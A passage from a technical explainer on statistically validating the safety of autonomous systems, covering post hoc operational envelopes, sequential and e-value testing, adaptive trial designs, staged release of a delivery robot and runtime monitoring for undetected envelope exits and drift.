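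Performance could always dip between two tested points. The robot might succeed on every run at 2.0 and 2.1 mm of rain an hour and still fail at 2.05, perhaps because drops of a certain size confuse a sensor. However many runs the developer adds, a narrow enough dip could fall between them. But if physics implies that the failure rate can't change by more than one percentage point for each 1 mm an hour change in rainfall, then the rate at 2.05 mm an hour must be within 0.05 points of the rate at 2.0. The developer has to justify that limit on how fast the failure rate changes independently of the test data, which can't prove it.

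Another option is to assume that performance improves steadily along known variables. *Isotonic subgroup selection* (Müller, Reeve and colleagues, 2023) develops a method based on this assumption. For a single variable, such as rainfall, and a robot that does no worse in lighter rain, the method works as follows.

1. Start with the driest run and test the hypothesis that the success rate there is below the target.
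2. Go through the other runs from the driest to the wettest, keeping a running total of successes. If the robot is below the target on the driest run, it must also be below it on all the wetter ones, so the total should grow slowly. Reject the hypothesis if the total ever gets too far ahead.
3. Repeat the test from the next driest run, using only that run and wetter ones, and continue until a test doesn't reject.
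4. Approve every rainfall up to that of the last run that passed.

Each test can use the full 5% because the order is fixed and the procedure stops at the first test that doesn't pass. The limits within each test are strict enough that the total can be checked after every run. In the version for yes-or-no outcomes, a 99% target requires 449 consecutive clean runs, compared with 299 in an ordinary test. If all 2,000 runs were clean, the method would approve rainfall up to the level in the 1,552nd driest run. The 448 wettest runs would provide evidence for drier conditions, but their own rainfall levels would not be approved.

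A slightly weaker assumption is enough. Performance may go up and down as long as every condition drier than an acceptable one is also acceptable. A robot that fails on dry, dusty pavements would break this rule, because its safe region would start at some minimum dampness.

With several variables, the conditions may have no natural order. Heavy rain at 2 km/h is neither clearly easier nor clearly harder than light rain at 6 km/h, so the method arranges the conditions in a network. Approving one condition also approves every tested condition that is easier in all respects, and frees its share of the error allowance for harder ones. But steady improvement alone no longer guarantees a useful answer. If operators always slow the robot down as the rain gets heavier, no run is easier than another in both speed and rain, so the runs provide almost no evidence about each other. Müller, Reeve and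 colleagues prove that in the worst cases of this kind, no valid method does better than one that ignores the data.

The clinical-trials paper tested how much damage a wrong assumption does, using simulated studies of 125 to 1,000 patients and an allowed error rate of 10%. It compared the isotonic method with one based on logistic regression, a standard model that assumes a particular shape for the relationship between risk and patient characteristics. Logistic regression approved more patients when that shape was correct. In one case with an irregular relationship, it included some unsafe patients in nearly every large simulated study, although they were a very small share of those it approved. The isotonic method stayed within the allowed error rate in that case. Both methods far exceeded 10% when the lowest drug exposures were also risky, which contradicts the assumption that less exposure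 is always safer.

The same paper applied both methods to 247 real patients, 27 of whom had an adverse event, to find patients with at least an 80% chance of avoiding the event. Both methods selected patients with low values of a variable related to drug exposure, and the isotonic method selected fewer. The target was lenient because it allowed a 20% risk when only 11% of the patients had the event.

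In a second example, Müller and colleagues looked among 1,067 arthritis patients for those whom a drug helped by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. They said that the 10% error rate could not be relied on, because earlier studies had chosen the two variables using the same data. The selection method corrected for the choice of region but not for the earlier choice of variables. A robot developer has the same problem if they learn from the failures that rain matters and then apply the isotonic method to rainfall using the same test runs.

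### Counting the runs that fixed the boundary

Engineers who design control systems have another way to use the same data twice, called the scenario approach. They count how many data points were needed to determine the design they got, rather than how many designs they could have chosen. If a few points would have produced the same design on their own, the others serve almost as a test set.

*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends it to requirements that played no part in the design. One example is a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, designed using 2,000 simulated versions of the aircraft with slightly different properties. Only four of them determined the controller. With near certainty, the chance that it would miss its design requirement on a new version was at most 1.53%. The controller was then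 checked against a stricter requirement, with a cost limit 20% lower, and missed it on 71 of the 2,000 versions. Adding those 71 to the original four gave 75, which put the upper bound on the chance of missing the stricter requirement at 6.94%, with no further simulations.

The method suits envelopes with simple boundaries. For example, a developer might draw 2,000 robot runs at random from normal operation, then set a speed limit just below the speed of the slowest run that failed. That one run determines the limit. By the formula, with 95% confidence, at most 0.34% of all runs are within the limit and still fail. If half of all runs are within the limit, at most about 0.7% of those fail.

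The rule that kept only failure-free conditions does much worse. Determining the envelope requires one failed run from each of the 35 excluded conditions, which raises the bound to about 2.8% of all runs. Since the envelope contains only an eighth of the runs, its failure rate could be as high as 22%.

The design rule also has to meet three requirements. It must produce the same design whatever the order of the data, keep that design when a new case is one the design already handles, and change the design when a new case is one it doesn't handle. A speed limit set by formula meets all three, but a limit that an engineer adjusts by judgement after watching the failures probably doesn't.

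### When the old data are enough

These methods correct only for the choices the developer declares. The developer must set the list of candidates, the order of testing or the assumption about steady improvement without using the results. If the results also influenced which variables to include or how to define them, the bound is too low. A reviewer should therefore ask for a dated list, or for a rule that clearly includes everything the developer might have done.

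The data must also come from the same conditions as later use, and the usual formulas require independent runs. A correction for 40 candidates does not account for 50 runs that shared one smeared lens, or for streets that change after release. A guarantee for every condition still holds if the mix of conditions changes, but not if the failure rate within a condition changes.

When the list of candidates is very long, the bound is valid but too loose to be useful. When the developer cut the 2,000 runs into 200 conditions, the naive bound was 0.22%. Allowing for all 2^200 subsets of those conditions raises it to 10.1%. With this correction, the finer division no longer makes the robot look safer than it is, but the developer still can't show that it meets a 1% limit.

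If the developer can do new runs, they are usually the better choice. Testing one envelope on new data takes 299 clean runs to show a failure rate of at most 1%. With the old data, the developer would need 666 clean runs if it had listed 40 candidate envelopes in advance, and 3,057 if the envelope could have been any subset of the 40 conditions. The robot's developer has only 250 and had no list, so the 500-run test is the practical option.

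Reusing old data is more attractive when there are plenty of them, new cases are expensive and the envelope was chosen from few options. For example, a hospital might have 10,000 labelled scans that the program has never seen, and 40 confidence thresholds listed before anyone looked at the program's errors. If the chosen threshold accepts 5,000 scans with 20 errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.75%, compared with 0.58% for a single threshold fixed in advance. That difference is small compared with the work of labelling thousands of new scans. Müller, Reeve and colleagues also mention that if a region is drawn on one set of data and fails a test on another, the developer is left with nothing, while a method that searches and tests together can still approve a smaller region.

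## Sequential testing and staged deployment

A fixed-size test, such as the delivery robot's 500 runs, produces a conclusion only at the end. Developers usually see results as they come in, and would like to stop early if the robot does well or change the envelope if it doesn't. Unlike a fixed-size test, a sequential test keeps its stated error rate when developers examine results as they arrive.

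### Stopping when the numbers look good

Suppose the developer recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every run and approves the robot as soon as the bound falls below 1%. If the robot's true failure rate is 1%, it has a 5% chance of passing with 299 clean runs. If it fails exactly once in those 299, the developer continues to 473 runs, where the bound is below 1% even with one failure. The chance of one failure in the first 299 runs followed by 174 clean runs is 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472, or 2.6%, which brings the total chance of passing to 7.6%, and each further extension adds a little more.

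| Developer gives up after | Chance of approving a robot that fails on 1% of runs |
|---|---|
| 299 runs | 5% |
| 473 runs | 8% |
| 628 runs | 9% |
| 2,000 runs | 17% |
| Never | 100% |

Each calculation is correct for a developer who makes it once, but repeating it adds error because the developer gets more chances to pass. Patra and Jha simulated studies that compared two groups and checked the data 100 times. Stopping at the first result that passed an ordinary significance test gave a false positive in 37.6% of studies, instead of the intended 5%.

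Car makers face the same temptation on test drives. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain that a maker whose fixed test fails can't extend it by driving further, because that would raise the error rate. The maker has to start a new test, and may have to modify the car first.

### Wald's test and planned looks

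Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two failure rates. For the robot, these could be the 1% limit and the 0.2% that the developer hopes for. After each run, the developer calculates how probable the results so far would be at each rate, then divides the probability at 0.2% by the probability at 1%. The developer approves the robot if this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, rejects it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues testing. α is the accepted chance of approving a robot with a 1% failure rate, and β is the accepted chance of rejecting one with a 0.2% failure rate.

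With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. The robot passes if its first 360 runs are clean, and it is rejected if it fails twice in the first 122. A robot that fails on 0.2% of runs has about a 94% chance of approval, and its test takes about 530 runs on average. A fixed test would need 773 runs to give it a similar chance. Because Wald's formulas are approximations, a robot that fails on 1% of runs has a 5.2% chance of passing, slightly more than α. Raising the upper limit to 20 keeps that chance to 5% or less.

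Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver assistance that compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one, because such a test can too often pass systems that are slightly worse than acceptable. Both rates that the test compares have to be at least as strict as the requirement. Betschinske and colleagues also found that Wald's test seldom shortens the minimum distance. At an error rate of 1%, it can do so only if the maker accepts more than about a 92% chance of failing a good system. The main advantage of Wald's test is that the maker can continue testing after a failure instead of starting again.

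They assessed ten ways of reducing test driving, including simulation and Bayesian statistics, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that testing selected risky situations still lacks a rigorous basis for deciding when to stop and for estimating the remaining risk.

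A group-sequential plan suits a committee that meets only a few times. The developer decides beforehand how much of the 5% error allowance can be used by each review, and calculates the pass marks from that. The plan below allows 2% by the first review, 3% by the second and 5% by the third. It uses less than these limits because failures come in whole numbers.

| Look after | Approve with at most | Error spent so far | Chance that a 0.2% robot has passed |
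|---|---|---|---|
| 400 runs | 0 failures | 1.8% | 45% |
| 800 runs | 2 failures | 2.7% | 80% |
| 1,200 runs | 5 failures | 3.9% | 97% |

### Betting against the claim that the robot is unsafe

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the system is not safe enough, so an unsafe system rarely produces a large value. To test the claim "the failure rate is at least 1%", the developer starts with an e-value of 1 and bets that the true rate is 0.2%. Each success multiplies the e-value by 0.998/0.990, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.010, or 0.2. The developer approves the robot if the e-value ever reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

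| Failures | Runs needed to reach 20 | Runs in a fixed test that allows as many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 299 |
| 1 | 574 | 473 |
| 2 | 775 | 628 |

Each failure adds about 200 runs. The difference between the columns is the price of being able to check after every run.

The guarantee holds no matter when or how often anyone checks the results, because the bet is at best fair if the true failure rate is 1% or higher. At 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.990) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, and at any higher rate it is less than 1. If 1,000 developers each start with £1, bet on every run of a robot that fails 1% of the time, and stop if they reach £20, their combined total stays at £1,000 on average, however long they play. If more than 50 of them reached £20 on average, that average total would exceed £1,000. So on average at most 5% ever reach £20. This argument is Ville's inequality.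 In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure gave 2.2% false positives.

A poor choice of bet can increase the number of runs needed, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. A robot that fails on 0.2% of runs reaches an e-value of 20 after about 620 runs on average. One that fails on 0.5% has half the allowed failure rate, but its e-value tends neither to grow nor to shrink, so it may never pass. A developer who is unsure which bet to choose can make several at once and average their e-values. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that this average is still a valid e-value even if its parts depend on each other.

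Wald's test suits a developer who wants a quick decision either way and gets each result promptly. A group-sequential plan is better when results arrive in batches and will be analyzed only a few times. E-values suit a developer who can't predict when people will check the results, or who may want to continue a test that has ended without approval. With any of these methods, a test that stops early tends to make the system look better than it is. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline by an international group of drug regulators and companies, warns that stopping a trial for good results biases the estimated effect, because trials stop when the data are extreme. For example, after 373 runs without a failure, the observed failure rate is 0%, but the developer has shown only that the true rate is below 1%.

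### Redrawing the envelope partway through

Sequential tests protect against the errors that come from checking results early, but not against those that come from changing the claim after seeing the results. Suppose a developer has made 300 runs, 60 in each of five conditions, with one failure, on wet pavement at dusk. The e-value is 2.2. If the developer now drops that condition and recalculates from the other 240 runs, the e-value rises to 6.9.

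A developer who keeps dropping conditions after they fail can end up approving an envelope that is no safer than what was dropped. Suppose all five conditions fail on 1% of runs. The developer tests them equally often, drops each one at its first failure, and counts the clean runs in those that remain. There is about a 30% chance that this count at some point reaches the 373 needed for approval.

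The developer therefore has to restart the evidence for the new boundary at 1 and count only runs made after the redraw. If the developer instead multiplied the old 2.2 by the new evidence and the product reached 20, the developer could conclude only that at least one of the two envelopes was safe enough, without knowing which. The developer can avoid restarting only if the plan named the narrower envelope in advance and corrected for the choice.

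### Narrowing a drug trial at a planned look

Adaptive enrichment trials use this exception. Researchers start with a broad group of patients, look at the results partway through, and may then recruit only from the subgroups that seem to benefit. The ENRICH trial tested early surgery for bleeding in the brain. After 175 patients, it stopped recruiting people with deep bleeds and recruited only those with bleeds in the lobes until it reached a total of 300.

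The draft ICH guideline covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial. Researchers have to specify every population they might select, when they will do the interim analyses, and the rule they expect to use to select a population. The guideline also advises limiting the number and complexity of changes.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, June 2026) shows that adaptive designs and e-value tests are formally equivalent. In an adaptive design, the developer calculates at the interim look how high the chance of a wrong pass can still be. Suppose the robot's plan allows one failure in 473 runs, and the first 200 are clean. A robot that fails 1% of runs would now have a 24% chance of passing. The developer may replace the remaining 273 runs with any test that such a robot passes at most 24% of the time, such as 142 clean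 runs. Dividing 24% by the robot's 5% chance of passing at the start gives 4.8, the e-value of the first 200 runs.

The developer has to do more to narrow the envelope. Suppose the plan names a wide envelope and a narrow one. Before approving the narrow one, the developer needs an e-value of at least 20 against the claim that it is unsafe, and another of at least 20 against the claim that both are unsafe. For the second claim, Brannath and Fischer's approach allows the developer to average the two envelopes' e-values. An e-value of 40 for the narrow envelope is therefore always enough, even if the wide envelope's e-value has dropped to zero. Reaching 40 takes 459 clean runs inside the narrow envelope, including any made before the look.

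Adaptive designs are meant to use the whole error allowance, which makes it easier for a good product to pass. E-value tests usually leave some of it unused, but in exchange the developer can extend the test later.

Planning the change in advance doesn't make the ordinary analysis reliable. In *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection*, Li, Stallard and colleagues (2026) simulated antidepressant trials that could continue with all patients or only one group. When the drug helped nobody but the trial continued with everyone, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only 88% of the time. Their average coverage across all possible decisions was 95%, which hid this shortfall. Corrected intervals reached 95% after each decision but were 12% to 27% wider.

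A second remedy is to shift recruitment gradually towards the better-looking group instead of dropping the other. In *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that this approach led to much less exaggeration in simulations. A robot developer could shift test runs in the same way, but shouldn't keep testing in a condition that has proved dangerous.

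The option to narrow can also prevent errors. *BOP2-ENR* (Takeda, Yimer and Kojima, 2026) studied a cancer trial design with two groups of patients. When the treatment worked in only one group, removing the option to narrow raised the error rate to nearly 100%.

### Sharing the error allowance between redraws

Testing each redrawn envelope only on data collected after the redraw keeps the test fair, but every new test is another chance to approve an unsafe envelope. A single limit on the probability of approving an unsafe envelope must therefore cover all the attempts together.

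One simple scheme gives half of the 5% to the first envelope, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The thresholds are 40, 80 and 160, and reaching them takes 459, 545 and 631 clean runs. Each redraw adds 86 clean runs to the requirement, and the total chance of a wrong approval stays below 5% however many redraws there are. The developer has to choose the scheme before the first run, and an abandoned attempt still uses up its share of the 5%.

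*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) divides the allowance so that later tests get more than they would under repeated halving. The first test gets about 49%, the second 13% and the tenth 0.7%, whereas halving would give the tenth only 0.1%.

Their system comes close to a staged release. A simulated robot steers around obstacles with a safety margin that makes up for errors in its model of its own motion. It starts with a large margin that its designers know is safe. As it moves, the software tests several smaller margins and switches to one only after gathering enough evidence for it. In a simple example with a 10% risk limit, each step within the margin multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each step beyond it by 0.55, so 62 consecutive steps within the margin bring the evidence past the threshold of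 20. Evidence that supports one margin also supports every larger one, so the software can test them all without dividing the allowed chance of error among them.

A certificate from this test shows only that the risk was below the limit at some point during the test. In one of the paper's examples, the risk later rose above the limit again. The researchers therefore start new tests at regular intervals and use a certified margin only while a bound on how much the risk could have risen stays small enough. The delivery robot's e-value has the same weakness. A value of 20 is evidence against a failure rate that stayed at 1% or more throughout the test, but the rate could have been low in June and high in November.

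Trakas and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze, with a 30% limit at each step on the risk of approaching danger faster than allowed. That limit would be far too high for the risk of a collision. In one setting, the best version used about 53% of the maximum margin on average, and the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The risk never exceeded the limit in these simulations, but it did in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs with two existing adaptive methods. The guarantee requires the designers to know how quickly the risk can change.

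### Releasing the robot in stages

A staged release starts with a small envelope and little exposure, and expands both as evidence accumulates. This plan for the robot uses invented details and reserves half of the 5% for the stages and half for redraws.

| Stage | Exposure | Evidence needed to widen | Trigger to stop or narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dry pavement in daylight, with an attendant beside each robot | At most 1,500 runs | 40 against a failure rate of 1% or more: 459 clean runs, plus about 200 per failure | Any injury, or an alarm value of 20, such as after three failures in the first 40 runs. Stop all runs. |
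| 2. Same conditions and attendants, with a larger fleet | At most 15,000 runs | 40 against a failure rate of 0.1% or more: 4,609 clean runs, plus about 2,000 per failure | Any injury, or an alarm value of 20, such as after three failures in the first 389 runs. Return to stage 1 with a new plan. |
| 3. Dry pavement without attendants, while attended robots test wet pavement | At most 5,000 unattended runs a month | The evidence from stages 1 and 2 again, from wet runs only | Any injury stops all runs. An alarm on wet pavement ends the wet runs, and one on dry pavement brings back the attendants. |

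Each stage can use the full 2.5%, as in fixed-sequence testing, because the developer takes the stages in a fixed order and can't skip any. In stage 3, runs on dry pavement don't count as evidence about wet pavement, since thousands of easy runs could hide a high failure rate on wet pavement.

The limit on exposure should depend on the results of the previous stage. After stage 2, the developer has evidence that the robot fails on fewer than 0.1% of runs, so 5,000 unattended runs a month should produce fewer than five failures on average. If five are too many, the developer has to lower the limit or aim to show a lower failure rate in stage 2.

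The alarm is a second e-value, which tests whether the robot is worse than the limit. In stage 1 the alternative hypothesis is a failure rate of 4%, so each failure multiplies the e-value by 4 and each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.99. A long run of successes can make the alarm slow to respond to new failures. After 500 successes, it would take 14 failures in a row for the e-value to reach 20, so the developer should restart it regularly. Repeated restarts cause more false alarms, but a false alarm only interrupts the service, so the developer can accept a higher chance of a false alarm than of a wrong approval.

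Late reports are another weakness. If customers take a week to complain about a damaged fence, the past week's runs will appear free of such damage. ICH warns that adaptive designs may not suit trials that recruit quickly compared with the time it takes to assess the outcome. A developer who doubles the fleet every few days has the same problem, and should count a run only after the time for reporting a failure has passed.

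The developer can also decide after each stage whether continuing is worth the cost. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a regulator that approves a product once its e-value reaches a threshold, while the developer chooses the size of each trial and when to give up. In simulations based on antibiotics, this arrangement produced over 35% more social benefit than standard trials. The regulator also paid part of successful developers' costs, so the gain may not come from sequential testing alone.

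### When deployment becomes the experiment

Staged release tests the robot on pedestrians who never agreed to take part, whereas patients normally consent to join a clinical trial. The 5% allowance limits the chance of wrongly widening the release, but has no effect on how many people the robot hits during a stage.

Defenders of staged release can reply that any first public use exposes people to an unknown risk, and that stages at least limit the number exposed. Unrestricted release would also be an experiment, with more subjects and no stopping rule. Medical researchers make a similar case for adaptive trials. ICH considers it an ethical advantage that stopping early can spare participants an inferior treatment. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that when a treatment helps only one group, enrolling everyone exposes the others to risk without benefit.

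Delaying deployment can also do harm. The trial design in *Identifying Treatment Effect Heterogeneity with Bayesian Hierarchical Adjustable Random Partition* (2025) keeps recruiting patients in groups where a treatment already seems to work, because ending access to it during the evaluation would raise ethical concerns. This argument is strong for software that finds cancers doctors miss, but few people would suffer if a grocery delivery robot arrived a year later.

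A developer should still learn what it can before involving the public. ICH says an adaptive trial should generally not replace proper earlier trials to find the right dose. By the same reasoning, the robot should first be tested with mannequins and paid volunteers on a closed site. Once it is on public pavements, people who don't profit from the release should have the power to stop it. Drug trials often have an independent committee that sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. A robot trial could have one too, with a member who represents pavement users.

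## Checking that operation stays inside the envelope

The tests described so far measure how often a system fails inside its envelope. People near the system also face failures when it strays outside the envelope and while it is stopping or handing over control at the boundary.

Suppose a driverless shuttle fails on 0.1% of trips inside its envelope, which excludes heavy rain. In service, 1% of its trips run into heavy rain without the shuttle or its operator noticing, and 10% of those trips fail. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%, about double the rate found in testing. More test trips inside the envelope wouldn't reveal this, and a shuttle that never failed inside the envelope would still fail on 0.1% of all trips.

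Adding the boundary gives a sum of three parts:

F = s_in f_in + s_exit f_exit + s_edge f_edge

Each s is the share of trips in a group, and each f is that group's failure rate. Here 2% of trips include a handover or a stop at the boundary, and 1% of those fail.

| Kind of trip | Share of trips | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope throughout | 97% | 0.1% | 97 |
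| Undetected exit | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| Handover or stop at the boundary | 2% | 1% | 20 |
| All trips | 100% | 0.217% | 217 |

*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish project on automated vehicles, similarly separates safe driving by the system, safe driving by the human, and safe transitions between them. In a bad transition, the system and the human may operate on different assumptions about who is driving, one may have to take control unprepared, or the handover may take so long that the driving gets worse. In one of the project's examples, a truck on a highway brakes to a standstill in its lane if the driver doesn't take over.

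Engineers call such a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the risk may still be high if other traffic is approaching fast. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a stop whose risk exceeds the accepted level doesn't count as a safe state, and that a vehicle leaves its ODD when the transition begins. The manoeuvre therefore needs its own tests, in the conditions that make it necessary.

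A vehicle can also become unsafe at the boundary of its envelope without changing how it drives. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, gives the example of German drivers, who learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that is 50 metres, which may be enough on a dry road but too little once it rains. Its researchers set two thresholds for deciding whether to drive on or stop. One is based on whether the vehicle can still brake hard enough if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop, and the other on how long it needs to restore a safe distance.

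### Four strategies for staying inside

In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Magnus Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose four strategies for ensuring that a vehicle stays inside its ODD. Warg summarises them and gives a top speed of 60 km/h as an example of the first. The table applies them to the shuttle.

| Strategy | Example | How the shuttle could still end up outside |
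|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the system | The software never drives faster than 60 km/h | The speed sensor reads too low |
| Check before accepting a trip | The shuttle refuses trips when the forecast shows heavy rain | The forecast is wrong |
| Settle the condition in advance | The map contains only roads without level crossings | Roadworks divert traffic onto another road |
| Measure while driving | A rain sensor triggers a stop | The sensor misses the rain |

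A developer should use the first three strategies where possible, because they don't depend on noticing a change in the middle of a trip. Weather and traffic usually need the fourth as well. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren reuse the strategies in a wider safety argument, but accept that a vehicle will sometimes be outside its ODD anyway. They call this a residual risk that will always be present and should shrink as evidence accumulates. A safety case therefore needs an estimate of how often the vehicle will be outside its ODD.

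### Finding exits that nobody noticed

The shuttle's record lists only the exits it detected, so it can't be used to estimate how many it missed. One alternative is to create exits deliberately by driving the shuttle on a closed track through artificial rain just below the limit, just above it and far above it. These tests show how often the shuttle fails to stop and what happens if it carries on. Weather records can then show how often heavy rain occurs in service. If 5% of trips meet heavy rain and the shuttle fails to detect it on a fifth of those trips, 1% of all trips include an undetected exit.

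A system must act on a condition outside its envelope as well as detect it. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) work through the argument for an automated truck that must not drive in heavy snow. The truck has to measure the snowfall correctly, recognise that it has left its ODD, and then stop. The standard template lacked the last step, so they added it. If the three steps succeed 95%, 99% and 98% of the time, the truck mishandles about 8% of exits from its ODD.

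Deliberate tests cover only the limits someone thought to test. To find other ways the shuttle left the envelope, the developer can audit a random sample of all trips, comparing each log with a source the shuttle didn't use, such as a nearby rain gauge or a person watching the video. The auditors shouldn't know which trips ended in a failure. Otherwise they may look harder for a reason to place those trips outside the envelope, which would make the system look safer inside it.

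Suppose the auditors examine 1,000 trips and find ten undetected exits. They would estimate that 1% of trips include an undetected exit, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.7%. Ten trips provide little evidence of how often the shuttle fails outside its envelope, so a cautious developer might assume that every undetected exit ends in a failure. Undetected exits would then have to be very rare. If the developer splits the 5% error allowance equally between the failure rate inside the envelope and the rate of undetected exits, 3,688 clean test trips inside the envelope and 3,688 audited trips without an exit would support an overall failure rate of at most 0.2%, before counting handovers.

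The detector also needs to be tested on conditions that were not used to tune it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the ODD. The second rejected pictures with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third looked for unusual signals inside the program. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

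| Monitors in use | Images with an error that got through | Good images wrongly rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Picture properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together removed about half of the errors by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have let errors through on 12% of images, so most of the improvement came from using the program less. The monitors were deliberately simple, and Dario and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

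Dario and colleagues then degraded the images. The picture-properties monitor caught every error caused by added noise, because it rejected nearly all the noisy images, but it caught only about 16% of the errors under medium frosted blur. A developer who tested it on noise alone would have thought it perfect. The written ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the data contained no weather readings, so the first monitor couldn't detect any of this damage. Ryan and McDermid warn that the written boundary may differ from the model's real limits, so even a monitor that enforces the boundary perfectly can miss those limits.

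### A harder mix of cases

The mix of cases inside the envelope can also become harder, as in the earlier example of a rainy month. Suppose the delivery robot's envelope includes three kinds of street, and a later test of 10,000 runs produced ten failures, or 0.1%. A year later, the developer has won more customers in the town centre.

| Street | Test runs | Failures | Failure rate | Share of runs in the test | Share a year later |
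|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8,000 | 4 | 0.05% | 80% | 50% |
| Busy | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |
| Shopping | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 5% | 20% |

Multiplying each failure rate by its new share gives 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 0.205%. The overall failure rate has doubled, although the robot hasn't changed. The developer can calculate this from the addresses on the orders, without waiting for injuries.

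The new figure is also less certain, because it depends heavily on the 500 runs in shopping streets. Three failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. If the rate were 1.5% and the other two estimates were right, the overall figure would be about 0.4%.

Reweighting assumes that the mix of streets may have changed but the failure rate on each kind of street has not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this kind of change a covariate shift, in which inputs become more or less common but the relationship between an input and the right answer stays the same. If Christmas crowds doubled the failure rate on every street and the mix of streets stayed as it was in the test, reweighting would still give 0.1% when the true rate was 0.2%. Reweighting also can't reveal a shift in something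 the developer didn't record, such as the number of children on the pavement, or produce a figure for a condition with no test runs.

### Monitoring after release

The developer therefore has to keep checking the system itself. Repeating ordinary statistical tests leads to wrong approvals before release and false alarms after it (Farran 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*). *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored automated scoring of language models on two datasets. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A monitor based on e-values did so on about 3%.

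A monitor that counts failures reacts only after they happen. Several monitors published in 2026 instead check calibration, meaning whether a system's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. This can give an earlier warning, because every prediction provides evidence. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* simulates a robot whose software estimates its position but ignores a steady drift in its motion. An e-value, which measures the evidence of miscalibration, grows whenever the true position falls outside the range that should contain it 90% of the time. The simulation ran 20 times at each of three levels of drift, with 500 steps per run.

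| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Typical step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the usual amount | 0 of 20 | – |
| Usual amount | 3 of 20 | 330 |
| Double | 9 of 20 | 143 |

The monitor raised alarms more often and sooner as the drift grew, but even at double the drift it raised none in 11 of 20 runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. An overall check can also miss a system that is overconfident in some cases and too cautious in others, according to the same paper, because the errors cancel out. Farran's monitor, which also estimates when a change began, took much longer to detect changes that affected only some of the inputs. A developer who worries about one condition, such as shopping streets, should monitor it separately and accept that evidence will accumulate more slowly.

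Some monitors are designed to ignore certain changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit models that responds when the model's predictions no longer separate safer loans from riskier ones as they should, but not when defaults rise across all loans. That may suit a bank in a recession. A robot developer would also need a monitor that detects overall increases, since a failure rate that doubled everywhere would be an emergency.

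The people or programs that judge failures can change too, so *Who Drifted* tests the judge separately from the system. The robot's developer could do something similar by mixing old videos, whose verdicts are already known, into those the reviewers see each month.

Once an alarm has reduced exposure, as in the staged release, the developer should investigate which part of the overall failure rate has grown. If more exits are going undetected, the developer should improve the detector or widen the safety margin at the boundary. If more stops are failing, the manoeuvre needs work. If the system is overconfident, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* suggests increasing its stated uncertainty until the system passes the check. The robot would then keep further from people and kerbs and move somewhat more slowly.

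Loba and colleagues also look first for the cause when a safety indicator, such as the share of heavy snowfall that a truck misses, crosses its threshold. They expect some early alarms to lead the developer only to revise the assumptions behind the indicator or the threshold itself. This can be reasonable if the original threshold was a guess. But a developer who raises the threshold after every alarm is fitting it to the results, as with a post hoc envelope.

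### When the envelope is too narrow

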